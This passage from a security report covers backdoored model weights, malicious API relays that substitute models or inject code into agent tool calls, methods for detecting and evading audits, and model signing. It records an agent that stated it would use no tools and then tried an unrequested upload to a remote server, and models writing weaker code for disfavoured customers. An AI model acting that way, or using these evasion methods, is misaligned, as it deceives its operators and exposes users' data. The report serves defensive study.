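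The second theorem covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces its random numbers with ones that only look random. No efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

This theorem applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. Large language models have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. The theorem rules out a scanner that works on every possible network, but it does not prove that a backdoor in a language model can stay hidden from someone who has the weights.

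The first theorem is also about classifiers, but the idea of a built-in signature check applies to other models too. In a 2024 study, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models (cited in Kaneko, 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*).

Kaneko also proves a result that helps defenders when the attacker used only poisoned training data. Let S be a set of prompts, each labelled as a trigger or not, and let B check whether the trained model's backdoor activates on a prompt x. Then h(x) = B(Train(S), x) is a trigger detector that makes mistakes only where the backdoor does. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and get a similarly accurate detector. If the trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't train it into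 the model this way either.

Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. In one test, the trigger depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. The attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides did no better than chance.

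A buyer usually has no examples of the trigger, so this result is more useful after an incident than before one. It is about working out the full trigger rule, which is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as the AI agents in *TrojanMaxxing* did.

### Whether attackers have used weight backdoors

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a weight backdoor that criminals planted in a model and distributed to real users. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* claims that this kind of attack "has already happened in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration.

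Backdoored models are publicly available. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two from Hugging Face for their tests, both with "backdoor" in their names. An intermediary who fine-tuned or quantised one of these and uploaded it under a new name could pass on the backdoor without the warning in the original name.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Hugging Face's file scanners look for malicious code, which a weight backdoor doesn't contain, and a user who happened to type the trigger might mistake the result for an ordinary error. But criminals have less reason to use a weight backdoor while simpler methods work. The qwen2-tiny attacker got a cryptocurrency miner onto other people's servers with a Python script and no model. A weight backdoor would be more useful against people who check for such scripts but let an agent run commands or read their email.

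## Substituted models and altered responses in resold API access

A customer who uses a model through a relay never receives its weights, so they can't scan them for a backdoor as someone who downloads a model can. They can examine only the returned text and the bill.

### Why people use relays

Besides lower prices and easier payment, relays can offer access from places the official services don't cover. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's API, which is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran. People with direct access use relays too, because one account can cover models from many developers.

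Zhang and colleagues call a relay a "shadow API" if it sells access to proprietary models on its own credentials, gets around regional blocks and doesn't disclose where it sends requests. They searched the code published with papers from two AI conferences for the addresses of such services, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 shadow APIs in 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the study came out. If one of these relays substituted another model, the results a paper reports for "GPT-5" may describe that model instead.

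A relay can have honest reasons for a low price, such as a promotion or a better deal on its own account, but it can also save a lot by substituting a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 prices of $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5 cents for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. A relay that charged for Opus and delivered Qwen would keep about 99% of the input fee.

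### What a relay's operator can do

The operator can switch models, edit answers, and store everything the customer sends, including any passwords or files in the conversation. The operator can also add hidden instructions, reduce how much the model reasons, and report more tokens than the model processed.

Encryption in transit doesn't prevent any of this, because the customer's encrypted connection ends at the relay. Encryption also lets the customer's software check that it has reached the computer at the address in its settings, but the customer has entered the relay's address there, so the check passes.

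A request may pass through several relays before it reaches the model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post about one of the main studies of relays, describes a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from a larger supplier, which uses the relay OpenRouter, and OpenRouter sends the request to the company running the model. All four can read and change the conversation, but the developer sees only the reseller.

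A tool call is the most dangerous thing for a relay to change. To run a command or use another tool, an agent's model writes a structured instruction, which software on the user's computer carries out. A relay can replace the web address in an installation command with an attacker's, or change the package name "requests" to "reqeusts", under which an attacker has published malware. The altered call still has the correct format. According to the same post, researchers tested four agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and none of them checked whether a tool call had changed on the way.

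### Relays that injected code and exposed credentials

In *Your Agent Is Mine* (April 2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues reported testing 28 paid relays from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify stores and 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment, gave it realistic tasks such as installing packages, and let it carry out every tool call the relay returned. They counted a relay as malicious only if it replaced a command or package with an attacker-controlled one.

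One of the 28 paid relays (3.6%) and eight of the free ones (2%) did this. One paid case is too little evidence to show which kind is safer.

Two of the free relays hid what they were doing. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other changed tool calls only if the agent was running commands without asking the user for approval, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. Other relays may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

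The researchers also sent planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service through the relays and watched for anyone using them. Someone used the credentials sent through 17 of the free relays. Another planted secret gave access to a cryptocurrency wallet, and one free relay emptied the wallet, which held less than $50. During the study, nobody used credentials sent through the paid relays, but an operator could have copied them to use later.

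An honest operator can also expose its customers by sending their traffic through an insecure relay. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other relays began to send their customers' traffic through them. The decoys received 440 Codex sessions containing 99 credentials. In 401 of these sessions, Codex was running commands without asking for approval, so anyone controlling the decoy could have run commands on the user's computer. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that the attackers who compromised LiteLLM had similar access to every request and response on affected systems.

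Users can set their agents to download only from approved websites and install only approved packages. In simulated attacks, this filter stopped every injected command and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by putting their malware on an approved website.

### Why a later study found no injected code

Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays in October 2026 and found no injected code. They asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 for programs and setup instructions, and screened 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, web addresses and commands. The screening flagged 91, and human reviewers judged all of them harmless.

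Liu and colleagues used a live agent that ran commands and handled credentials, whereas Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless requests without credentials and never ran anything the relays returned. Wu and colleagues' test therefore would not have triggered the relay that looked for unattended Rust and Go projects.

The relays in the two studies also came from different markets. Most in the first study were free and came from Chinese-language sites. Those in the second had English websites, charged by usage and accepted credit cards or PayPal.

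The second study could easily have found no injected code even with the same test and the same market. If one paid relay in 28 injects code, a random sample of 20 has a 48% chance, (27/28)^20, of containing no such relay. Wu and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 0.09% for the share of responses with a confirmed injection, assuming the responses are independent. But all 3,332 responses came from 20 relays, so this limit is weak evidence of how many relays are malicious. The two results are compatible, and the first is better evidence about the risk to someone running an agent.

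Wu and colleagues sent requests that declared a dummy tool, with a setting that told the model not to use it. Four relays returned a total of 30 calls to the tool anyway, 24 of them from a single relay. The official APIs returned none, and no calls appeared when the researchers repeated the test. The calls were harmless, and the relays may have lost the setting while translating the request. Still, an agent that relies on the relay to enforce such a setting could run a tool that its user has switched off, so the software on the user's computer needs to check that a tool is allowed before running it.

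### Extra tokens on the bill

Customers pay by the token, and the relay reports how many they used. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten commercial relays in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* and found pricing deviations and downgraded models.

Wu and colleagues compared token counts for identical requests. For one short question, OpenAI's own API reported 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. In all, five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API.

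Most of the extra tokens were labelled as cached, which means the server had already processed the same text and could reuse the work at a lower price. This would make sense if the relay added the same long instructions to every request. For example, one relay's surplus of about 59,500 tokens fits the instructions of a coding tool that the relay seemed to wrap around each request. But a relay can also make up a number, and the customer can't tell which happened.

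Six relays let customers look up their balance, and all six charged the listed prices for the tokens they reported. One of them was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. It charged about 17 times as much for the input of the 36-token question as it would have using OpenAI's count, a difference that a customer comparing only the price per token would have missed. The charge was still less than a tenth of a cent, but an agent can make thousands of requests.

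### Evidence of substituted models

Zhang and colleagues chose three of the 17 shadow APIs to audit more closely, based on their popularity and the range of models they offered. They tested eight models on each between September and December 2025. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs.

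The researchers used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to find out which model was answering. It sends a fixed set of prompts and compares the responses with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the model the relay had named. One relay charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, but its answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

Some of these matches are doubtful. At two relays, the fingerprint for "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, another small open model. Yet "GPT-5" at these relays scored at most 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, solved only 3% of the same problems, so GLM-4-9B could hardly have come so close to GPT-5. The relays may have changed something, but they probably didn't substitute GLM-4-9B.

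The fingerprints also failed to reveal a serious problem. They identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three relays, even though its performance on the medical questions had collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays ran the real model but reduced its reasoning to save money.

Estimates of LLMmap's false alarm rate vary widely. In a controlled test by Zhang and colleagues, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, which would mean about one false alarm if 24 honest services were tested. Fang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 5 of 16, which would mean seven or eight false alarms in 24. The audit is good evidence that these relays often failed to match the official service, but weaker evidence that 46% of the models were substitutes.

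Wu and colleagues compared accuracy instead. For each of two models, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times and flagged a relay if its accuracy differed significantly from the official API's for either model. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more.

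If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). The researchers also didn't choose the relays at random, and they expanded the sample after seeing early results. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that cheap relays are worse.

The differences that led to flags ranged from small to very large. One cheap relay's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model. Another relay was flagged because its GPT-6 Astra scored 94%, compared with 99% for the official model.

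Even a large drop in accuracy doesn't prove substitution. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, the official Claude Opus 5 got 20 of 40 questions right, but only 6 when instructed to say explicitly when it didn't know an answer. A relay that adds a similar instruction to every request could lower the genuine model's accuracy.

Other price comparisons give mixed results. Across their 24 combinations, Zhang and colleagues found no link between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy, though 24 is a small sample for such an analysis. Fang and colleagues studied seven relays that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed their test at five relays, and the more expensive version failed at one. Within a single relay, the cheapest option therefore looks like a poor choice, but paying more doesn't guarantee a version that passes.

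A relay can also change within weeks. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven gained or lost a flag. Some of the seven had been close to the threshold in the first test. But one relay, which charged the official price, went from matching GPT-6 Astra to scoring 25 points below it. When asked the same question repeatedly, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. The relay may have started sending part of its traffic to an older model.

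### How many questions a test needs

A relay that diverts only some requests to a substitute model is harder to catch. Suppose the real model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and the substitute answers 50%. If the relay diverts a fifth of the requests, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The tester then has to distinguish 82% from 90%, even though both scores can vary by chance.

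The standard formula for the number of questions on each side, official and relay, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1476) / 0.0064, or about 290 questions per side.

A tester would need about 17 questions per side if the relay diverted every request, and about 1,030 if it diverted a tenth of them. A relay operator who diverts fewer requests is therefore much harder to catch, but also saves less money.

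A tester needs fewer questions when the real model answers them correctly much more often than the substitute. If the real model answered 99% correctly and the substitute 10%, a tester would need about 40 questions per side to detect that a fifth of requests were being diverted. Asking 125 different questions once each also gives more information than asking 25 questions five times each, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

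Questions that expose one substitute may not expose another. Wu and colleagues simulated diversion by mixing official answers with answers from cheaper models. Their test always detected the mixing when Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers in place of GPT-6 Astra, but only 4% of the time when the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra. Luna's knowledge is more recent than Astra's, so questions about recent events couldn't distinguish the two.

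### Tests that look beyond accuracy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the full text of a model's answers, which contains more information than whether the answers are right. A tester sends the same 25 or so prompts, about ten times each, to a trusted copy of the model and to the service. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the service is probably not running the model in the same way as the trusted copy.

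This method can detect fine-tuning and quantisation as well as a complete swap. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per test, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. The services belonged to nine companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so customers of well-known companies could also receive something other than the published model.

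Fang and colleagues detect substitutes by asking about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Common facts don't distinguish models because most answer them correctly, and a model asked about something too obscure gives a different answer each time. The useful questions fall between these extremes, where a model answers consistently but other models answer differently. Suppose a model always gives 1931 as the opening year of a little-known bridge that opened in 1934. The wrong date is as useful as a right one for detecting a substitute, which is unlikely to make the same mistake.

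The test uses facts with numerical answers that the official model proposes and repeats under different settings. Because the official model still sometimes disagrees with its earlier answers, the test measures how often this happens and flags a relay whose disagreement rate is significantly higher. With 16 models, it caught all 155 substitutions that could have benefited a relay and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services. In simulations where a relay diverted only some requests to a cheap model, the test reached a 95% detection rate once the diverted share was between 15% and 34%, depending on the models.

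Fang and colleagues then tested 28 models sold through six relays and flagged seven (25%). Six of the seven were sold as Claude models. One test of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents, plus the cost of preparing the questions.

Testers who have the model's weights can measure how likely the model would have been to write each answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which generates about 100 answers on a local copy and ranks the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, its answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

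*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. If a model chose a common word 90% of the time and a rare word 10% of the time at each position, its 100-word answers would contain about 10 rare words on average, with a standard deviation of 3. An answer with 25 rare words would be 5 standard deviations above that average. The actual test does the same calculation with the probability of every token, counts the answers more than 3 standard deviations above the average, and flags the service if there are too many.

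### Honest services that differ from each other

Two honest companies can run the same model and get different text. They may use different temperatures, which control how random the model's word choices are. They may also discourage repetition, add default instructions or store the weights at different precisions. Many companies don't publish these choices.

A test that ignores ordinary differences in instructions and settings wrongly flags honest companies. Fang and colleagues checked five unsubstituted models under six combinations of instructions and settings, and Model Equality Testing flagged 29 of the 30 cases. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the same method to tolerate ordinary differences, it failed to detect a service that diverted 10% of its requests, even with a sample of 200 requests.

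API-TAIL adjusts for temperature before counting unlikely answers. A higher temperature makes rare words more common in every answer, whereas partial substitution produces a few answers that stand out. Mei and colleagues also ran the real model under 16 to 19 ordinary combinations of settings and set the limit high enough for nearly all the resulting batches to pass.

Researchers collected 143,955 responses from services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B and from possible substitutes. On 26 services they considered honest, their test for substitution had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting substitution from 200 requests when 10% of traffic was diverted. The researchers simulated this diversion by mixing responses, so these are not detection rates for real dishonest relays. They judged the services' honesty from company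 documentation and a short test, and an undisclosed substitute could have passed both.

API-TAIL's weakest result involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version of one of the models. In one setting with long answers, the test had at most a 7% chance of detecting Qwen3.6-27B, even when it supplied a quarter of the responses. But the test usually flagged a company that openly added its own instructions to the same model. API-TAIL also requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it to check GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

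### Relays that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the relay treats test questions like any others. An operator who recognises a published set of questions can send them to the real model and everything else to a substitute. LLMmap's fixed prompts make this easy. Fang and colleagues can produce new questions for each test and phrase them like ordinary requests, but an operator could still give better service to new accounts or to customers suspected of testing.

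A relay can also train its substitute model to pass a fingerprint test. Wu and colleagues cite GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint. Passing is therefore weaker evidence that the model is genuine if the relay expects to be tested.

### Moonshot's checks of companies that host its models

Some developers check the services that run their models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies host them for paying customers. Moonshot noticed that results differed between hosts. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that customers often choose a host by speed and price and may overlook differences in accuracy, which also affect Kimi's benchmark results.

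According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check sends a host the same conversations that Moonshot has run on its own API. It then compares when the model calls a tool and what the call contains. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 1,703 on the host Fireworks, all in the correct format. Checking only the format would miss this difference in when the model calls a tool.

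Even an honest host can return faulty responses. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran Moonshot's published weights with vLLM, a widely used program for hosting models. Moonshot's own API had made 1,286 tool calls in the same check without a formatting error, but the post calls the developer's first results "broken". The problem was in the software set-up, not the weights. A customer of such a host could easily have concluded that it had substituted a cheaper model.

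Moonshot AI later released a broader set of checks with its K2.6 model. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives official scores for mathematics and for reading text in images, along with the settings that produced them. Hosts can use these to find their own mistakes, and customers can compare hosts without paying for a full set of official answers. But because the tests are public, a dishonest host could run the real model on the tests and a cheaper one on other requests.

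## Does the TV-box failure carry over to AI models?

Infected TV boxes reached buyers because five things were true at once:

1. An intermediary can change the product before it reaches the buyer.
2. The changed product still does its advertised job.
3. The buyer can't inspect it.
4. The seller doesn't check it.
5. Someone profits from the change.

The first and last premises give somebody the means and a motive, and the other three explain why nobody stops them. If all five hold for a product, some buyers will probably get a harmful or substituted version without noticing. These premises aren't enough to predict how many, because that also depends on how many intermediaries are dishonest.

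All five conditions held for the T95. Anyone could order a batch and add firmware, the box still played films, its owner couldn't examine the system software, and marketplaces sold it without finding the malware. Vasilyeva suggests that ad fraud may have been profitable enough to pay for the rest of the operation.

### Testing the premises on models

Relays fit the argument best. The operator can change any request or answer, and a relay that charges Claude Opus prices for a small open model keeps nearly the whole fee. The customer sees only text and a bill. According to Liu and colleagues, no model provider enforces a cryptographic check that would reveal changes made between the model and the customer's software. The fourth premise holds almost automatically, because the operator is also the seller. The second is weaker than it was for boxes because a substitute model often gives worse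 answers, but few customers have the real model's answers to compare.

The comparison with TV boxes fits re-uploaded weights less well, because a user can sometimes check a copy against the developer's original, and hubs scan files. But the case of the account Mir2k showed that a stranger can add a trojan to a model file and try to profit from it, and the hubs' scanners missed that file.

For fine-tuned checkpoints, the comparison with TV boxes is weakest on profit. A fine-tuner can plant a backdoor with a trigger that ordinary tests miss and hub scanners don't look for. But nobody appears to have documented criminals making money from such a backdoor, though they already make money from ordinary malware in a model's files.

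Plugins are easier to inspect because many are readable code or plain instructions. Few users read them, though, and a later update can change what they do, as postmark-mcp's did. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how one malicious entry in a shared registry can spread to every agent that installs community plugins automatically. Checking digests doesn't help, because each agent receives exactly the file the attacker published.

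| Premise | Re-uploaded weights | Fine-tuned checkpoints | Plugins | Relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary can change it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Still does its job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; answers may be worse |
| Buyer can't inspect it | Partly; exact copies are checkable | Mostly | Partly; few people read the code | Yes |
| Seller doesn't check it | Partly; scanners miss some malware | Mostly; scanners ignore behaviour | Partly; bad plugins still get listed | Yes; the operator is the seller |
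| Someone profits | Yes | From malware in files; no known case for weights | Yes | Yes |

### Defences that box owners didn't have

Someone who downloads a copy of published weights can compare it with the original, bit for bit. No T95 buyer could do this, because even Milisic found no clean firmware to use as a reference. The objection therefore holds for exact copies, since a matching digest rules out any change by an intermediary. But a fine-tuned checkpoint has no original to match. Its weights are supposed to differ from the base model's, and a list of the differences doesn't show which ones taught the model medicine and which planted a trigger.

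Another difference is that weights are only numbers and can't open a network connection. The Canadian AI company Cohere writes in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that many businesses rely on this and assume that running a model on their own servers keeps their data in-house. That is true of a chatbot, but an agent can run commands that send files anywhere the computer can reach. Goldberg made this point in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* by training an open model to respond to the phrase "summarize today's meetings".

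Still, the owner of an agent can often cut it off from the internet. A streaming box needs a connection to work, but an agent that summarises internal documents may not. An agent that has to browse websites or install software is harder to confine.

A downloaded model also can't receive new instructions from its publisher the way a T95 could. Whoever plants a backdoor in weights has to choose the behaviour in advance, then wait for a trigger to appear in the input or find a way to insert one. Relays and plugins that update themselves don't have this limit.

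Hubs can also scan every file they host, which marketplaces can't do with physical boxes. Düzgün's search covered all 3.3 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup, the tool checks chat templates and leftover data without running the model, and can rebuild a clean file with identical weights. That makes a model file easier to clean than an infected T95.

Scanning a model's files doesn't show how the model will behave when its input contains a trigger, so a hub could scan everything it hosts and still distribute a backdoored checkpoint.

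### Why the rates can't be ranked

HUMAN found BADBOX on 80% of the devices it bought from online retailers. Liu and colleagues found 9 of 428 relays (2.1%) injecting code, and Düzgün found 5 malicious repositories among 226,310 with GGUF files (0.002%). The first rate is about 36,000 times the last, but that ratio doesn't measure how risky a TV box is compared with a model file.

The studies chose what to examine in very different ways. HUMAN started by buying a TV-box model already known to be infected. Liu and colleagues tested relays from particular marketplaces and public communities, 400 of them free, so their figure may not apply to relays that businesses pay for. Düzgün avoided an unrepresentative sample by searching every public repository still on the site.

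HUMAN and Düzgün's tool could also detect different things. HUMAN could take apart a device's firmware and watch its traffic. But some apps in the related ad fraud showed no ads if the device's internet address belonged to one of four large cloud companies, so a test run from one of those companies' data centres would have missed the fraud. Düzgün's tool looked for malicious templates and hidden data, so it would not have detected a backdoor in the weights.

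The relay figure covers only injected code. A broader definition that also counted the 17 relays that exposed planted credentials and the one that emptied a wallet would double or triple the rate, to between 4% and 6% (18 to 27 relays), depending on how many relays fall into more than one group.

The choice of denominator matters even more for the model files. Five bad repositories amount to one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files, but only one in 655,000 of all the repositories Düzgün searched.

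Both numbers count uploads, so they don't measure the chance that a given download is malicious. If the five repositories had attracted 100 times as many downloads as the average one, about one GGUF download in 450 would have been malicious. The rate per upload would have been the same if nobody had downloaded them, but the risk to users would have been zero. The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found in May displayed about 100 times as many downloads as all five combined, though that count was probably inflated.

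Nobody appears to have made a fair comparison of the three products. It would need samples drawn in proportion to what people buy, download or use, and the same definition of harm for all three.

### When the maker is the suspect

Under the five premises, an intermediary is to blame. But Google's case against Videostrong showed that a maker can plant the malware itself. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees raised a similar worry about Chinese AI developers.

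The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report produced with the House's China committee, compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees warn that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

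One of the report's examples supports this. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) recounts how Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, and users who wanted to avoid Chinese models had no label to check.

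The comparison with Huawei is also weaker because AI models can be faster to replace than a carrier's radio towers. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

Some of the report's other findings concern different dangers. For example, it says someone could strip most of the safeguards from a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu for an estimated $4,400, reducing its refusals of harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That would endanger the people an attacker used the model against, rather than a company that runs it for customer support.

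The report also draws on a September 2026 advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse six Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American models, obtained partly through a grey market of relays known as "transfer stations". If the accusation is true, it is a reason to distrust the developers' business conduct, but it isn't evidence that their models harm users.

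### Code that depends on the customer

The most direct evidence for the chairs' worry comes from tests in which a model wrote worse code for some customers than for others. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) describes a study by the security company CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek's models were more likely to write flawed code when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers politically sensitive. The difference in quality doesn't show that anyone intended it, despite FDD's title.

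Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports a similar test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by the company Hirundo. When the request named a US defence contractor instead of a Chinese one, the app was 19% more likely to be hackable. This is a relative increase, so if half of the apps for the Chinese contractor had been hackable, about 60% of those for the American one would have been. When the request named a Hong Kong democracy group as the customer, the app was 28% more likely to expose its users' secrets to one another.

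Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps it had measured disappeared. This suggests that the weaker code was a side effect of political training, though it doesn't rule out a deliberate choice. Hirundo markets the fix, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also published the altered model on Hugging Face, and anyone who uses it is trusting another fine-tuner's checkpoint.

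### The attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026 Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send data to a server in Beijing. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, as part of a Microsoft benchmark for security agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs were installed, and tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud storage. The upload failed because Cohere's test machine had no internet access.

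*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the model's downloads at more than three million, not counting the many quantised copies. Alibaba, which competes with Cohere, had not commented by then.

Several findings count against a planted backdoor. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a normal rule when given the same prompt again. The security company Check Point then replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times, letting the model fill in the destination. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the model produced 52 different addresses, some of them invalid. An attacker who wanted the data would presumably have trained the model to use an address that worked.

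*ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for completing tasks. If Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to the company's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said his company's models had also developed strange habits in training and that intent was hard to determine.

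Wes points out that Check Point's replays began after the model had decided to run a command, so they can't measure how often it starts an upload that nobody requested. Such an upload could expose the user's data even if its cause were innocent. If the model attempted one in every 100,000 calls, a company whose agents make a million calls a day would average ten attempts daily, and on an ordinary laptop they could succeed.

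### Judging a model by its origin or by tests

The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and high-risk infrastructure, with a narrow process for exceptions. In an earlier letter quoted by MeriTalk, lawmakers wrote that companies adopting these models are "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". On this view, the decision to allow a model should depend on its maker's incentives and the government the maker answers to, because tests can't settle whether the model is safe.

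The claim about tests has good support. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argues that as long as a model's training data are secret, nobody can conclusively rule out that it adds backdoors to the code it writes. War on the Rocks points out that a model with a backdoor can pass leading safety benchmarks. But both arguments apply equally to an American model with secret training data. And since a few hundred poisoned web pages might be enough to plant a backdoor, the attacker doesn't have to work for the developer or live in the same country.

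The opposite view is that buyers should test the model itself, wherever it comes from. A rule based on origin excludes harmless Chinese models and doesn't stop an intermediary from altering an American one. Buyers also need to know the origin to apply the rule, and Composer 2's users didn't. Testing can find real problems, as Hirundo did by requesting the same app for different customers, but it covers only what testers think to check.

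A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a buyer believes a model has a harmful hidden behaviour with probability p, and a test would catch it with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the remaining probability is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a model from a distrusted maker has a 10% chance of containing a hidden behaviour, and one from a trusted maker has a 1% chance. If the distrusted maker's model passes a test that catches 90% of hidden behaviours, its risk falls to 1.1%, about the same as for an untested model from the trusted maker. If the test catches only 20%, the risk is still 8.2%. A rule based on who made the model therefore makes most sense when makers differ a lot and tests are weak. Nobody has reliable figures for how much makers differ or how well tests work, and scanners that do well on backdoors planted by researchers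 may do much worse on a government's.

The chairs recommend combining the two approaches. Along with the bans, they call for a systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a standard for recording where models come from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

A company can also limit the damage without settling the dispute. Wes argues that replacing a model and tightening its permissions require different evidence. The single unrequested upload in the Qwen incident is reason enough to restrict where an agent that writes detection rules can send files, even though it doesn't prove a backdoor.

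## Signing model files and recording their history

Whether buyers judge a model by its maker or by tests, they need to know that they are running the file the maker released or the testers examined. A signature can show that their file is an exact copy. If someone has converted or fine-tuned the model, buyers also need a provenance record, which is a signed account of what went into the file, who made it and with which tools.

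### How a developer signs a model

A model usually consists of several files, and an attacker may need to change only one. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released OMS, a signature format that covers all of a model's files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program computes a digest of each file and lists the digests in a manifest. A model with four weights files, a settings file, a tokenizer and a chat template would have seven entries. The program then signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

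Developers can sign with a secret key that they keep for years, but anyone who steals it can sign files in their name. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by using a new key each time. The developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the new key to that account.

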